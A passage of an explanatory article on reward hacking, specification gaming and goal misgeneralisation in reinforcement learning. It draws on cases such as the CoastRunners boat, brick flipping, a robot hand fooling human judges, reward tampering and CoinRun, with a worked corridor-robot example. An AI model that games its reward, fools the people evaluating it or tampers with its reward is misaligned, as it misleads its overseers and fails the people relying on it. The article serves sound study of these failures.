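# Operationalisation failures in reinforcement learning: earning a specified reward without grasping the task

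## From an abstract task to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number it receives after each action. Engineers use this method to train programs that play games, control robots or hold conversations. Often they want something that no number quite captures, such as a parcel delivered to the right person or an answer that helps the person who asked. They therefore have to turn the aim into states, actions, a reward and a set of training situations, and the program learns from that version of the task.

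In the social sciences, operationalisation means turning an abstract aim into something measurable. An operationalisation failure occurs when an agent does well on the measurable version of a task without achieving or grasping the abstract one. "Operationalisation failure" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. It covers faults with quite different origins, so more specific terms are needed to tell them apart.

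### Agents, policies and returns

The usual definitions are those in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, chiefly in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is the part that learns and decides, and the environment is everything else. Even a robot's motors and sensors count as environment, as does the calculation of the reward, because the agent cannot change them at will.

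At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. One of the textbook's examples is an office robot that collects empty drinks cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go back to its base and recharge. The robot receives a reward of +1 for each can, and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice the policy is usually a trained neural network.

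A Markov decision process, or MDP, formalises this arrangement. It consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A delivery robot's state would break this condition if it left out whether the robot was still holding its parcel, because the results of an action would then depend on something missing from the state. Real sensors often show only part of the state, and engineers call that part an observation.

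The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards over time and not merely the next one. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the next step, as $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, five steps away, and as about 0.14 twenty steps away. At a discount of 0, only the next reward counts, and the closer the discount is to 1, the more distant rewards count. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never stops. For example, an endless series of rewards of 1 has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at a discount of 0.9. When the interaction is divided into separate attempts, such as games of chess or trips through a maze, each attempt is an episode, and the designer can add up its rewards without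 discounting.

The approach rests on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They also distinguish a goal that belongs to the agent from one that belongs to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue it, a distinction missing from the wording of the hypothesis. The second case is the common one in practice. Even where the hypothesis is true, it guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, not that the designer has written it.

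Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved and leave out hints about how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for captures, it might find a way to take pieces even at the cost of the game. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a subtler mistake. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot does not get any better at escaping. The problem is probably that slow and quick escapes both have a return of exactly 1, so escaping sooner does not increase the return. Giving −1 for every step in the maze, or discounting the rewards, would give quicker escapes a higher return without changing the task the designer had in mind.

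### Operationalisation and construct validity

Many theories in the social sciences use constructs, which are abstractions that nobody can observe directly. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) defines operationalising a construct as developing specific methods for measuring it concretely. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) gives socioeconomic status as one example. A researcher cannot measure a person's status directly, but can ask about income and treat the answer as a sign of status. This assumes that income reflects status, so it will rate a medical student, or a retired couple with a small pension and a large house, too low. Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state such assumptions and test them before using the measurements.

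Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it stands for. The psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished six aspects of it, which the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists. They concern the content of the measure, its theoretical foundation, whether the structure of the score matches that of the construct, whether the score carries over to other populations, settings and tasks, whether it predicts outside criteria, and what harm its use might do. According to the textbook, machine learning practitioners are familiar mainly with the predictive aspect. No single check establishes construct validity. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) argues, for economics, that each further check narrows the range of plausible measures, and that judging which one answers the question requires theory and knowledge of the setting.

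The same questions apply to a reward function. Does it cover everything the designers care about? Will a high score still mean success in a building the agent has never seen? A rising return during training is not enough to answer either question, because the return is calculated from the reward function and so cannot be independent evidence that the function is valid. The engineer is also in a worse position than the sociologist. A survey question about income mostly just records people's answers, whereas training pushes an agent's behaviour towards whatever the reward favours, including anything the designers got wrong.

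### What the designer has to fix

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the engineer's work into four steps: characterise the desired behaviour, write a reward function whose best policy produces that behaviour, train an agent, and check whether the agent behaves as expected. Most published research concerns the training step. Current algorithms do not reliably find the best policy, however, so even a correct reward can lead to disappointing behaviour, and engineers end up looking for whichever reward makes a particular algorithm produce something satisfactory. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025) calls the difference between what practitioners intend and what the trained policy does the "intent-to-behavior gap", a term that also covers ordinary failures to learn. Those failures are visible in the agent's poor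 return, but operationalisation failures are harder to notice because the return is good.

Besides the reward, the designer has to decide at least what the agent observes, which actions it has, when an episode ends and which situations the agent meets in training. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues, 2018) describes these decisions for an industrial robot arm that had to learn to bring its fingertip to a target.

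They let the agent observe the angles and speeds of the joints, the distance and direction from fingertip to target, and its own previous action. They first considered direct joint position commands as the actions, but the untrained policy then moved the arm so violently that it triggered emergency stops, so they chose joint speeds instead. The reward was the negative of the distance to the target. They dropped the penalty on large torques that a simulated version of the task had included. Each episode lasted four seconds and began with the arm in the middle of its permitted 70 by 50 centimetre area and the target at a random point inside it.

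With this set-up the arm learned reliably, in about three hours per run. Adding a random delay, averaging two milliseconds, to the motor commands ruined learning altogether. Letting the agent act every 80 milliseconds instead of every 40 improved its performance, while intervals of 8 and 160 milliseconds made it worse. These settings are not part of the abstract task of reaching for a target, yet they affected whether and how well the agent learned to do it. The reward gave much less trouble, probably because getting the fingertip to the target is nearly the same task as making a measurable distance small. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar observation about games, where a win or a loss is a simple signal that a program can compute. Outside games such a signal may not exist, and designers fall back on a proxy reward, which is easier to measure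 and stands in for what they want.

Kenton and colleagues show how the other decisions can go wrong. If a conversational agent practises on simulated people, its observations may include quirks that real people do not have, and what it learns may transfer badly to real conversations. The choice of learning algorithm also matters. They cite work by Orseau and Armstrong (2016) on agents that people sometimes interrupt. Q-learning, a common algorithm, converges on a policy that ignores the interruptions, but SARSA, a close relative, does not. If a designer wanted the agent to ignore interruptions and picked SARSA, inspecting the reward would not reveal the mistake.

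### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed locating such mistakes by distinguishing three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is what they implement, and the revealed specification is what the system does, or the objective one would infer from watching it. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the levels with a robot. The ideal specification is that it moves a mug within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot does with real mugs. They also give an office example, in which management wants employees to understand a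 subject and requires them to attend a yearly training session, but the employees mostly ignore the session while sitting through it.

The failures discussed here fall at different places on this scale. Specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, starts from a gap between the ideal and design specifications. The reward omits something, and the agent's behaviour exploits the omission. In goal misgeneralisation, the gap lies between the design and revealed specifications, since an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations even though its training specification was correct (DeepMind, 2022). A shortcut policy, which earns reward through cues that merely accompany success in training, also belongs between design and revealed, although no gap shows until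 the cue stops accompanying success. When designers frame the problem too narrowly, ideal and design differ in something other than the reward, for instance because the agent lacks an action that the task requires. Finally, an agent may know the intended task and game the reward anyway. The three levels cannot distinguish this from ordinary specification gaming, because both exploit a gap between ideal and design and the levels do not describe what an agent knows.

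These classifications depend on how much one counts as specification. Kenton and colleagues use the word broadly, to cover the environment and the training algorithm as well as the reward, and they treat a designer's failure to foresee new situations as another form of misspecification. On that reading, some cases of goal misgeneralisation are also design errors, because the designers should have trained the agent in more varied situations. This reading has some merit, since varied training is often the obvious fix. But it makes nearly every failure a misspecification, so the word no longer helps to find the fault. The narrower use, in which the design specification is the reward or other objective that the designers wrote down, separates cases where the reward is wrong from cases where the agent learns the wrong thing from a good reward.

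### A parcel in a corridor

The failures are easier to compare in a small invented task. A robot carries a parcel along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a doormat in cell 5. Its designers made the following choices.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Intended task | The recipient gets the parcel |
| State | The robot's cell, the parcel's position and the recipient's cell |
| Actions | Left, right, put down, pick up |
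| Reward | +1 each time the robot puts the parcel down on the doormat in cell 5 |
| Discount | 0.9 |
| End of episode | None |
| Training situations | The robot starts at cell 1 with the parcel, and the recipient is always at cell 5 |

Most recorded cases of specification gaming were discovered only after training or deployment, when somebody noticed odd behaviour. Researchers build toy tasks with a deliberate gap between the reward and the true goal so that they can measure exactly how much a remedy helps. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes one such task, in which an agent does simulated cleaning.

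In the corridor, the intended task is the ideal specification and the reward is the design specification; the revealed specification depends on the policy the robot learns. The reward does not depend on the recipient. The designers used a doormat as a proxy for the recipient, who stands in the same cell as the doormat throughout training.

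## Specification gaming, when the reward misses the intended outcome

The corridor robot earns its reward by putting a parcel down on a doormat, even if the parcel never reaches its recipient. An agent games its specification when it satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers also call this reward hacking. People do it too. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the right answers without learning the material. By 2020 they had collected around 60 examples from artificial agents.

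Whether such behaviour is a failure depends on what one wanted from the agent. A researcher who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms wants to know which one scores the most points, so an agent that does this through a loophole has done well. For someone who wants a robot to stack bricks, exploiting a loophole is a problem. Krakovna and colleagues place both kinds of surprise on the same spectrum as Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished expert players and was pivotal in the game. It was welcome because the program's objective, winning, was also what its makers wanted. They add that there is no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. Doing so requires knowing what the designers intended, which the reward function does not specify.

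### The boat and the brick

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent on this score. They had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

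The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed so that it hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally. Circling earned a high score because the targets kept coming back and the agent got no reward for finishing the course.

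Human players already know what a race is, but the agent had only the score to learn from. Its circling is good evidence that a high score did not require understanding racing, but weak evidence about whether the agent could have understood it. OpenAI's proposed remedies all bring in knowledge from outside the score: demonstrations by human players, people's judgements of how well an episode went, or a "common sense" reward inferred from many similar games. Inferred rewards can also be wrong. An agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn to treat leaving the road as a minor fault even where the stakes are much higher.

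In the other classic case, from robotics, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*). A reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for anything else matched the task, but the agent did not learn to stack with that reward alone, because random movements are very unlikely to produce a stack. The team therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, a practice known as reward shaping. Being close to the brick earned 0.125 and grasping it earned 0.25. Further rewards grew smoothly as the gripper neared the brick and as the brick neared its place on the stack.

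Grasping also needs a measurable definition. The team counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, reasoning that only a held brick could be so high. One version of the reward, tried during the design process, measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. The agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, which is much easier than gripping, lifting and placing it. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the point was on the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down.

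Another of the team's agents grasped the brick but did not stack it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. This case is less famous but perhaps more troubling, because each reward was sensible by itself and nothing was measured from the wrong place, yet the combination still favoured the wrong behaviour.

Popov and colleagues eventually trained policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. They found two approaches that worked. One used the full set of shaping rewards. The other gave only a reward of 1 for a finished stack, but started training episodes at points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. Some episodes then began close to success, so the agent could discover the reward without intermediate rewards that it could exploit.

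### A loop in the corridor

The corridor robot has an opportunity much like the boat's. It starts in cell 1 with the parcel and needs four moves to reach the doormat in cell 5. Putting the parcel down is its fifth action, so the reward of 1 is discounted to $0.9^4$, or 0.656. If the robot then leaves the parcel alone, its total return is 0.656.

But the robot can also pick the parcel up, and the designers reward it *each* time it puts the parcel down on the mat. If it alternates between the two actions for ever, it receives another reward at every second step:

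$$0.9^4 + 0.9^6 + 0.9^8 + \dots = \frac{0.656}{1 - 0.81} \approx 3.45$$

The loop returns more than five times as much as a single delivery, and no other policy does better, since every new reward requires a pick-up first. Giving future rewards less weight would shrink this advantage but not remove it. At a discount factor of 0.5, the loop still returns a third more than a single delivery.

The simplest repair is to end the episode at the first delivery. All terms after $0.9^4$ then disappear, and the return depends only on how soon the robot puts the parcel down, so the best policy is to walk straight to the mat and deliver. This repair removes only the loop. The reward function is unchanged and still uses delivery to the doormat as a proxy for delivery to the recipient.

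If the episode has to continue, the designers can penalise undoing a delivery by as much as they rewarded the delivery. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based". To make them potential-based, the designer assigns every state a number $\Phi$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Suppose the potential is 1 when the parcel lies on the mat and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, putting the parcel down earns 0.9 and picking it up loses 1. The pick-up comes one step later, so its discounted penalty is also 0.9, and a round of the loop earns nothing. The same cancellation happens on any route that returns to its starting state. Potential-based shaping can therefore help an agent to learn without rewarding it for going round in circles, but it cannot correct a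 bad reward because it does not change the ranking of policies.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Fixing loopholes one at a time leaves open whether some proxy rewards have none. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of this. They compare two reward functions in the same environment, one true and one proxy, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

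$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, moving from one policy to the other can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may give equal returns to two policies that differ in true return, but it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true return.

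"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because ignoring one room can create ties between outcomes but can't reverse the owner's preferences. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms clean. Ignoring differences in value can cause the same problem. A proxy of 1 per room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen, although the two rooms together are worth only 2.5. Roughly, a designer can leave details out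 if all of them together matter no more than any one detail that remains.

To generalise beyond such examples, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that a policy's return is linear in its visit counts. The discounted visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less:

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a), \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

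The second equation is the definition of return with its terms grouped by state and action instead of by time. The policy and the environment determine the visit counts, and the reward function assigns a reward to each visit. In the corridor, the only action with a nonzero reward is putting the parcel down in cell 5. Its visit count is 0.656 for a robot that delivers once and 3.45 for a robot that loops, and these are also their returns.

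Suppose the designers' true reward is 1 for every step that ends with the parcel beside the recipient. The two policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver once and leave the parcel | 0.656 | 6.56 |
| Pick up and put down for ever | 3.45 | 3.45 |

The order is reversed, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

A proxy is unhackable if it is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or equivalent, ranking all policies exactly as the true reward does. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues is that these are the only unhackable proxies on any set of policies that contains an open set. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with close enough action probabilities.

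In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. If the set of policies is open, a short enough move from any point in it, in any direction the environment's dynamics permit, leads to another policy in the set. Because return is linear in the visit counts, the points with the same true return as a given policy lie on a flat surface, with higher true returns on one side and lower on the other. The points with the same proxy return as that policy lie on another flat surface through it. If the two surfaces cross at an angle, there is a wedge between them where the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. Because the set is open, it contains a policy in that wedge, so the proxy is hackable.

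An unhackable proxy must therefore have the same flat surface as the true reward. Its return must also rise on the same side, since otherwise any increase in the proxy's return would lower the true return. Both rewards therefore rank all policies in this neighbourhood the same way, and by linearity this agreement extends to the whole set, so the proxy is equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem covers the set of all policies that may choose actions at random, because that set contains an open set. In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that ignores the kitchen was unhackable when the robot either always or never cleaned each room. It becomes hackable when the robot can clean a room some of the time. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. One that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return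 of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also applies to the policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best. It also applies to policies that are almost, but not entirely, deterministic.

The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues argued that, for any true reward, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward, provided at least two policies have different visit counts. That condition is slightly too weak. With exactly two policies, a non-trivial proxy must rank one above the other, so it either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one straight line.

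The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. Along the way, the order of two policies must flip, and they must tie before it does. The reward at the first new tie is the proxy, because it ties policies that the true reward ranked differently but reverses no ranking. If all the visit counts lie on a line, every pair of policies ties at the same moment and the proxy is trivial. Otherwise, one can choose a path that avoids this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the correction as minor, which seems fair, since the excluded case is easy to avoid. The finite result gives a designer only limited reassurance, because it guarantees that a safe proxy exists for a given list of policies, but not that the proxy is simpler to write than the true reward or that it stays safe when training produces a policy that was not on the list.

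### Goodhart's law

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no learning algorithm would ever find it. The definition also treats both directions of disagreement alike. A dishwashing robot could in principle earn a low proxy return and a very high true one by solving climate change instead of washing dishes, but nobody needs to guard against this. Hackability therefore does not guarantee hacking. Skalse and colleagues report that when Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxies by hand for nine settings and trained agents on them, reward hacking occurred in five.

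Goodhart's law describes what usually happens as training continues. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Exam results, for instance, reflect knowledge fairly well until the incentive to pass is strong enough that students cheat. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) turned this into a testable prediction that an agent's true return should first rise and then fall as it optimises a proxy harder.

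They tested it in thousands of small artificial environments, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in varying proportions to make proxies closer to or further from the true reward. They optimised each proxy with increasing strength and recorded the true return. This return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, a pattern they describe as "common (albeit not universal)". The figure depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often a reward written by an engineer will fail. But the effect appeared with randomly generated proxies, which shows that it does not require unusual carelessness by a designer.

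Visit counts explain the shape of the curve. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and optimising a proxy means moving through this solid in the direction that increases the proxy return. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true return almost always increases at first. Once the agent reaches a face, it can only increase the proxy return further by sliding along that face, which may lower the true return. Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall. They also find that the effect is less severe in agents with short horizons.

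The corridor robot might well follow such a curve, because it has to discover delivery before the loop. If it first learns to deliver the parcel and leave it alone, its true return rises to 6.56. When it later learns to pick the parcel up again, its true return falls to 3.45 while its proxy return keeps growing. An engineer who stopped monitoring the robot after the first successful deliveries would think the reward worked as intended.

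### Comparison with a reference policy

A fall in true return from its peak is not always a disaster, so a usable definition of reward hacking has to say how low the return must go. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that a definition should set a threshold of true return below which hacking has occurred. They also want it to distinguish a reasonable proxy from a reward that never reflected the task, since an agent trained on the negative of the true reward does badly without hacking. They call Skalse's unhackability "clearly too restrictive" as a standard for reasonable proxies, because almost nothing except the true reward meets it.

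Both parts of their definition use a reference policy, which they call the base policy. It represents the behaviour that designers have in mind when they write the reward, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy $\tilde R$ is acceptable if it correlates with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - m}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

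Here $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the average proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a simulated motorway on which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised the proxy, however, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely and the average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps never got onto the motorway. Human drivers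 almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation seen in normal driving did not hold under the new policy.

They found the same pattern in four other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions. In a simulation of diabetes patients, it put the price of insulin ahead of health. A chatbot learned from a small model of human preferences, while a larger model served as the true reward. A tomato-watering robot earned extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered to it. The table gives the median true returns over five training runs.

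| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column shows results for a remedy that follows from the definition. If a proxy is trustworthy in the states the reference policy visits, the agent should optimise it without straying too far from those states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with suitable scaling, the change in true return is at least the improvement in proxy return minus a penalty for the difference in visit counts. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty has to be. It matters that the penalty applies to visits and not just to the choice of actions. In the diabetes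 simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost identical to the reference action by action, but it leads to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The table reports results for the best penalty strength tried, which an engineer who cannot measure the true reward would find harder to choose.

In the corridor, the reference policy could be a robot that delivers the parcel once and leaves it there. Under this policy, the proxy and the true reward have a weak positive correlation of about 0.19. The looping robot's true return of 3.45 is below the reference's 6.56, so it is reward hacking. The remedy would also work, because the reference robot never picks a parcel up from the mat, which makes the penalty for doing so infinite. If the reference is instead a slow robot that wanders and delivers only on its thirteenth action, its true return is 2.82. The looping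 robot now does better than the reference and no longer counts as hacking, although its behaviour has not changed.

Skalse's definition is for an engineer who wants to know, before training, whether a reward is safe under any amount of optimisation by any algorithm. It almost never is, which is a reason to test the trained policy rather than rely on the reward. Laidlaw's definition is for someone deciding whether to deploy a trained policy or keep the existing system. It gives more useful answers, but they depend on choosing a good reference. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues for a comparison with what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. Anything below this baseline is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase has made things slightly worse. Without a robot, the corridor's recipient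 would never see the parcel, so even the looping robot is an improvement by this measure.

### Whether this is only bad reward design

One could object that these cases reveal nothing about reinforcement learning, because the designers rewarded the wrong thing and the agents did what was rewarded. The solution would then be to write better rewards. Krakovna and colleagues agree about the cause, which they say is the misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". The corridor example supports the objection, since ending the episode at the first delivery prevents the loop. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trace many cases to ordinary misjudgements, such as underestimating how small rewards for checkpoints add up. They repair such rewards with corrections learned from people's preferences.

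The objection is right about where the fault lies, but it is less convincing if it means that competent designers would avoid it. Popov's team were experts and wrote a faithful reward first, but their agent could not learn from it, and the trouble began with the additions that made learning possible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say designers usually find such mistakes by repeatedly writing a reward, training, observing and editing. They suspect that this process is slow and requires expertise that many people who need such agents lack. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once policies may be random, any useful proxy that does not rank policies perfectly allows some reversal, so good design can make reversals rarer or harder to reach but cannot remove them all.

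A reward that has worked so far may also fail with a better learning algorithm. A weak algorithm may never find an intricate solution that exploits a small mistake in the reward, so its behaviour stays closer to what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that specifying the task correctly can become more important as algorithms improve. Skalse and colleagues cite Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that many researchers had used as a test for years with unremarkable results. In 2021, a team that had improved the optimisation found that the robot could move by cartwheeling, which was so much faster than any earlier policy that it broke the simulator.

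Some mistakes are in the simulator rather than the reward function. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it. Designers can replace a written reward with one learned from human judgements, but the agent can then learn to fool the judges. In one experiment, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in language models, which developers train on proxies built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks.

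Outside a simulator, the agent may even be able to change what defines its reward, which researchers call reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system whose objective is to satisfy its users' preferences. The system could give people good directions to where they want to go, or it could earn just as much reward by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

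## Goal misgeneralisation, when the reward is right and the learned goal is wrong

The designers of the corridor robot can repair its reward by giving +1 when the robot puts the parcel down at the recipient's feet, and then ending the episode. This leaves no loop to exploit, and the doormat is no longer a proxy for the recipient. But the recipient still stands in cell 5 throughout training, so a robot that learns to carry parcels to cell 5 earns the same reward as one that learns to carry them to the recipient.

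If the robot learns to carry parcels to cell 5 and keeps doing so after the recipient moves, it is showing goal misgeneralisation. It competently pursues the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They took the term from researchers at DeepMind, whose paper *Goal Misgeneralization* came out later that year.

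Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming in how well the agent scores on its training reward. The circling boat in CoastRunners scored very well, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly once the situation changes. An agent can also score badly because it has lost its competence, as some Atari agents do after small changes to their games, but then it no longer pursues any particular goal.

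Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the agent's learned goal matches the training objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can fail together if the designers specify the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly.

Engineers need to know whether an agent has lost its competence or learned the wrong goal, because the usual remedy for lost competence can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of what its actions lead to and a separate model of reward. Improving the first model would probably make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the reward model is biased, it would also make the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

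### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got to the end of the level competently but generally ignored the coin.

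In training, "move right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. But the agent did not ignore the coin entirely. It missed the coin less often than the researchers calculated a player who could not see it would.

Agents trained with the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of levels failed far less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. The original agent's network could therefore have learned to go for the coin, but its training had never required it to.

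### Keys and chests

In another of their experiments, the agent walked through a maze containing keys and chests. It picked up any key it came across, used one key for each chest it opened, and received a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

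Collecting keys had been a necessary step towards the intended goal, unlike running to the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys partly because an agent makes progress on collecting keys more often than on opening chests.

### Actor and critic

PPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, trains two parts of the agent together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and it learns from the critic's estimates of how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, those estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

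The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had been during training. The actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there, whereas it would have stopped in front of the wall if it had shared the critic's goal. The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned about the coin. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic alone would have been wrong.

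### An expert and an anti-expert

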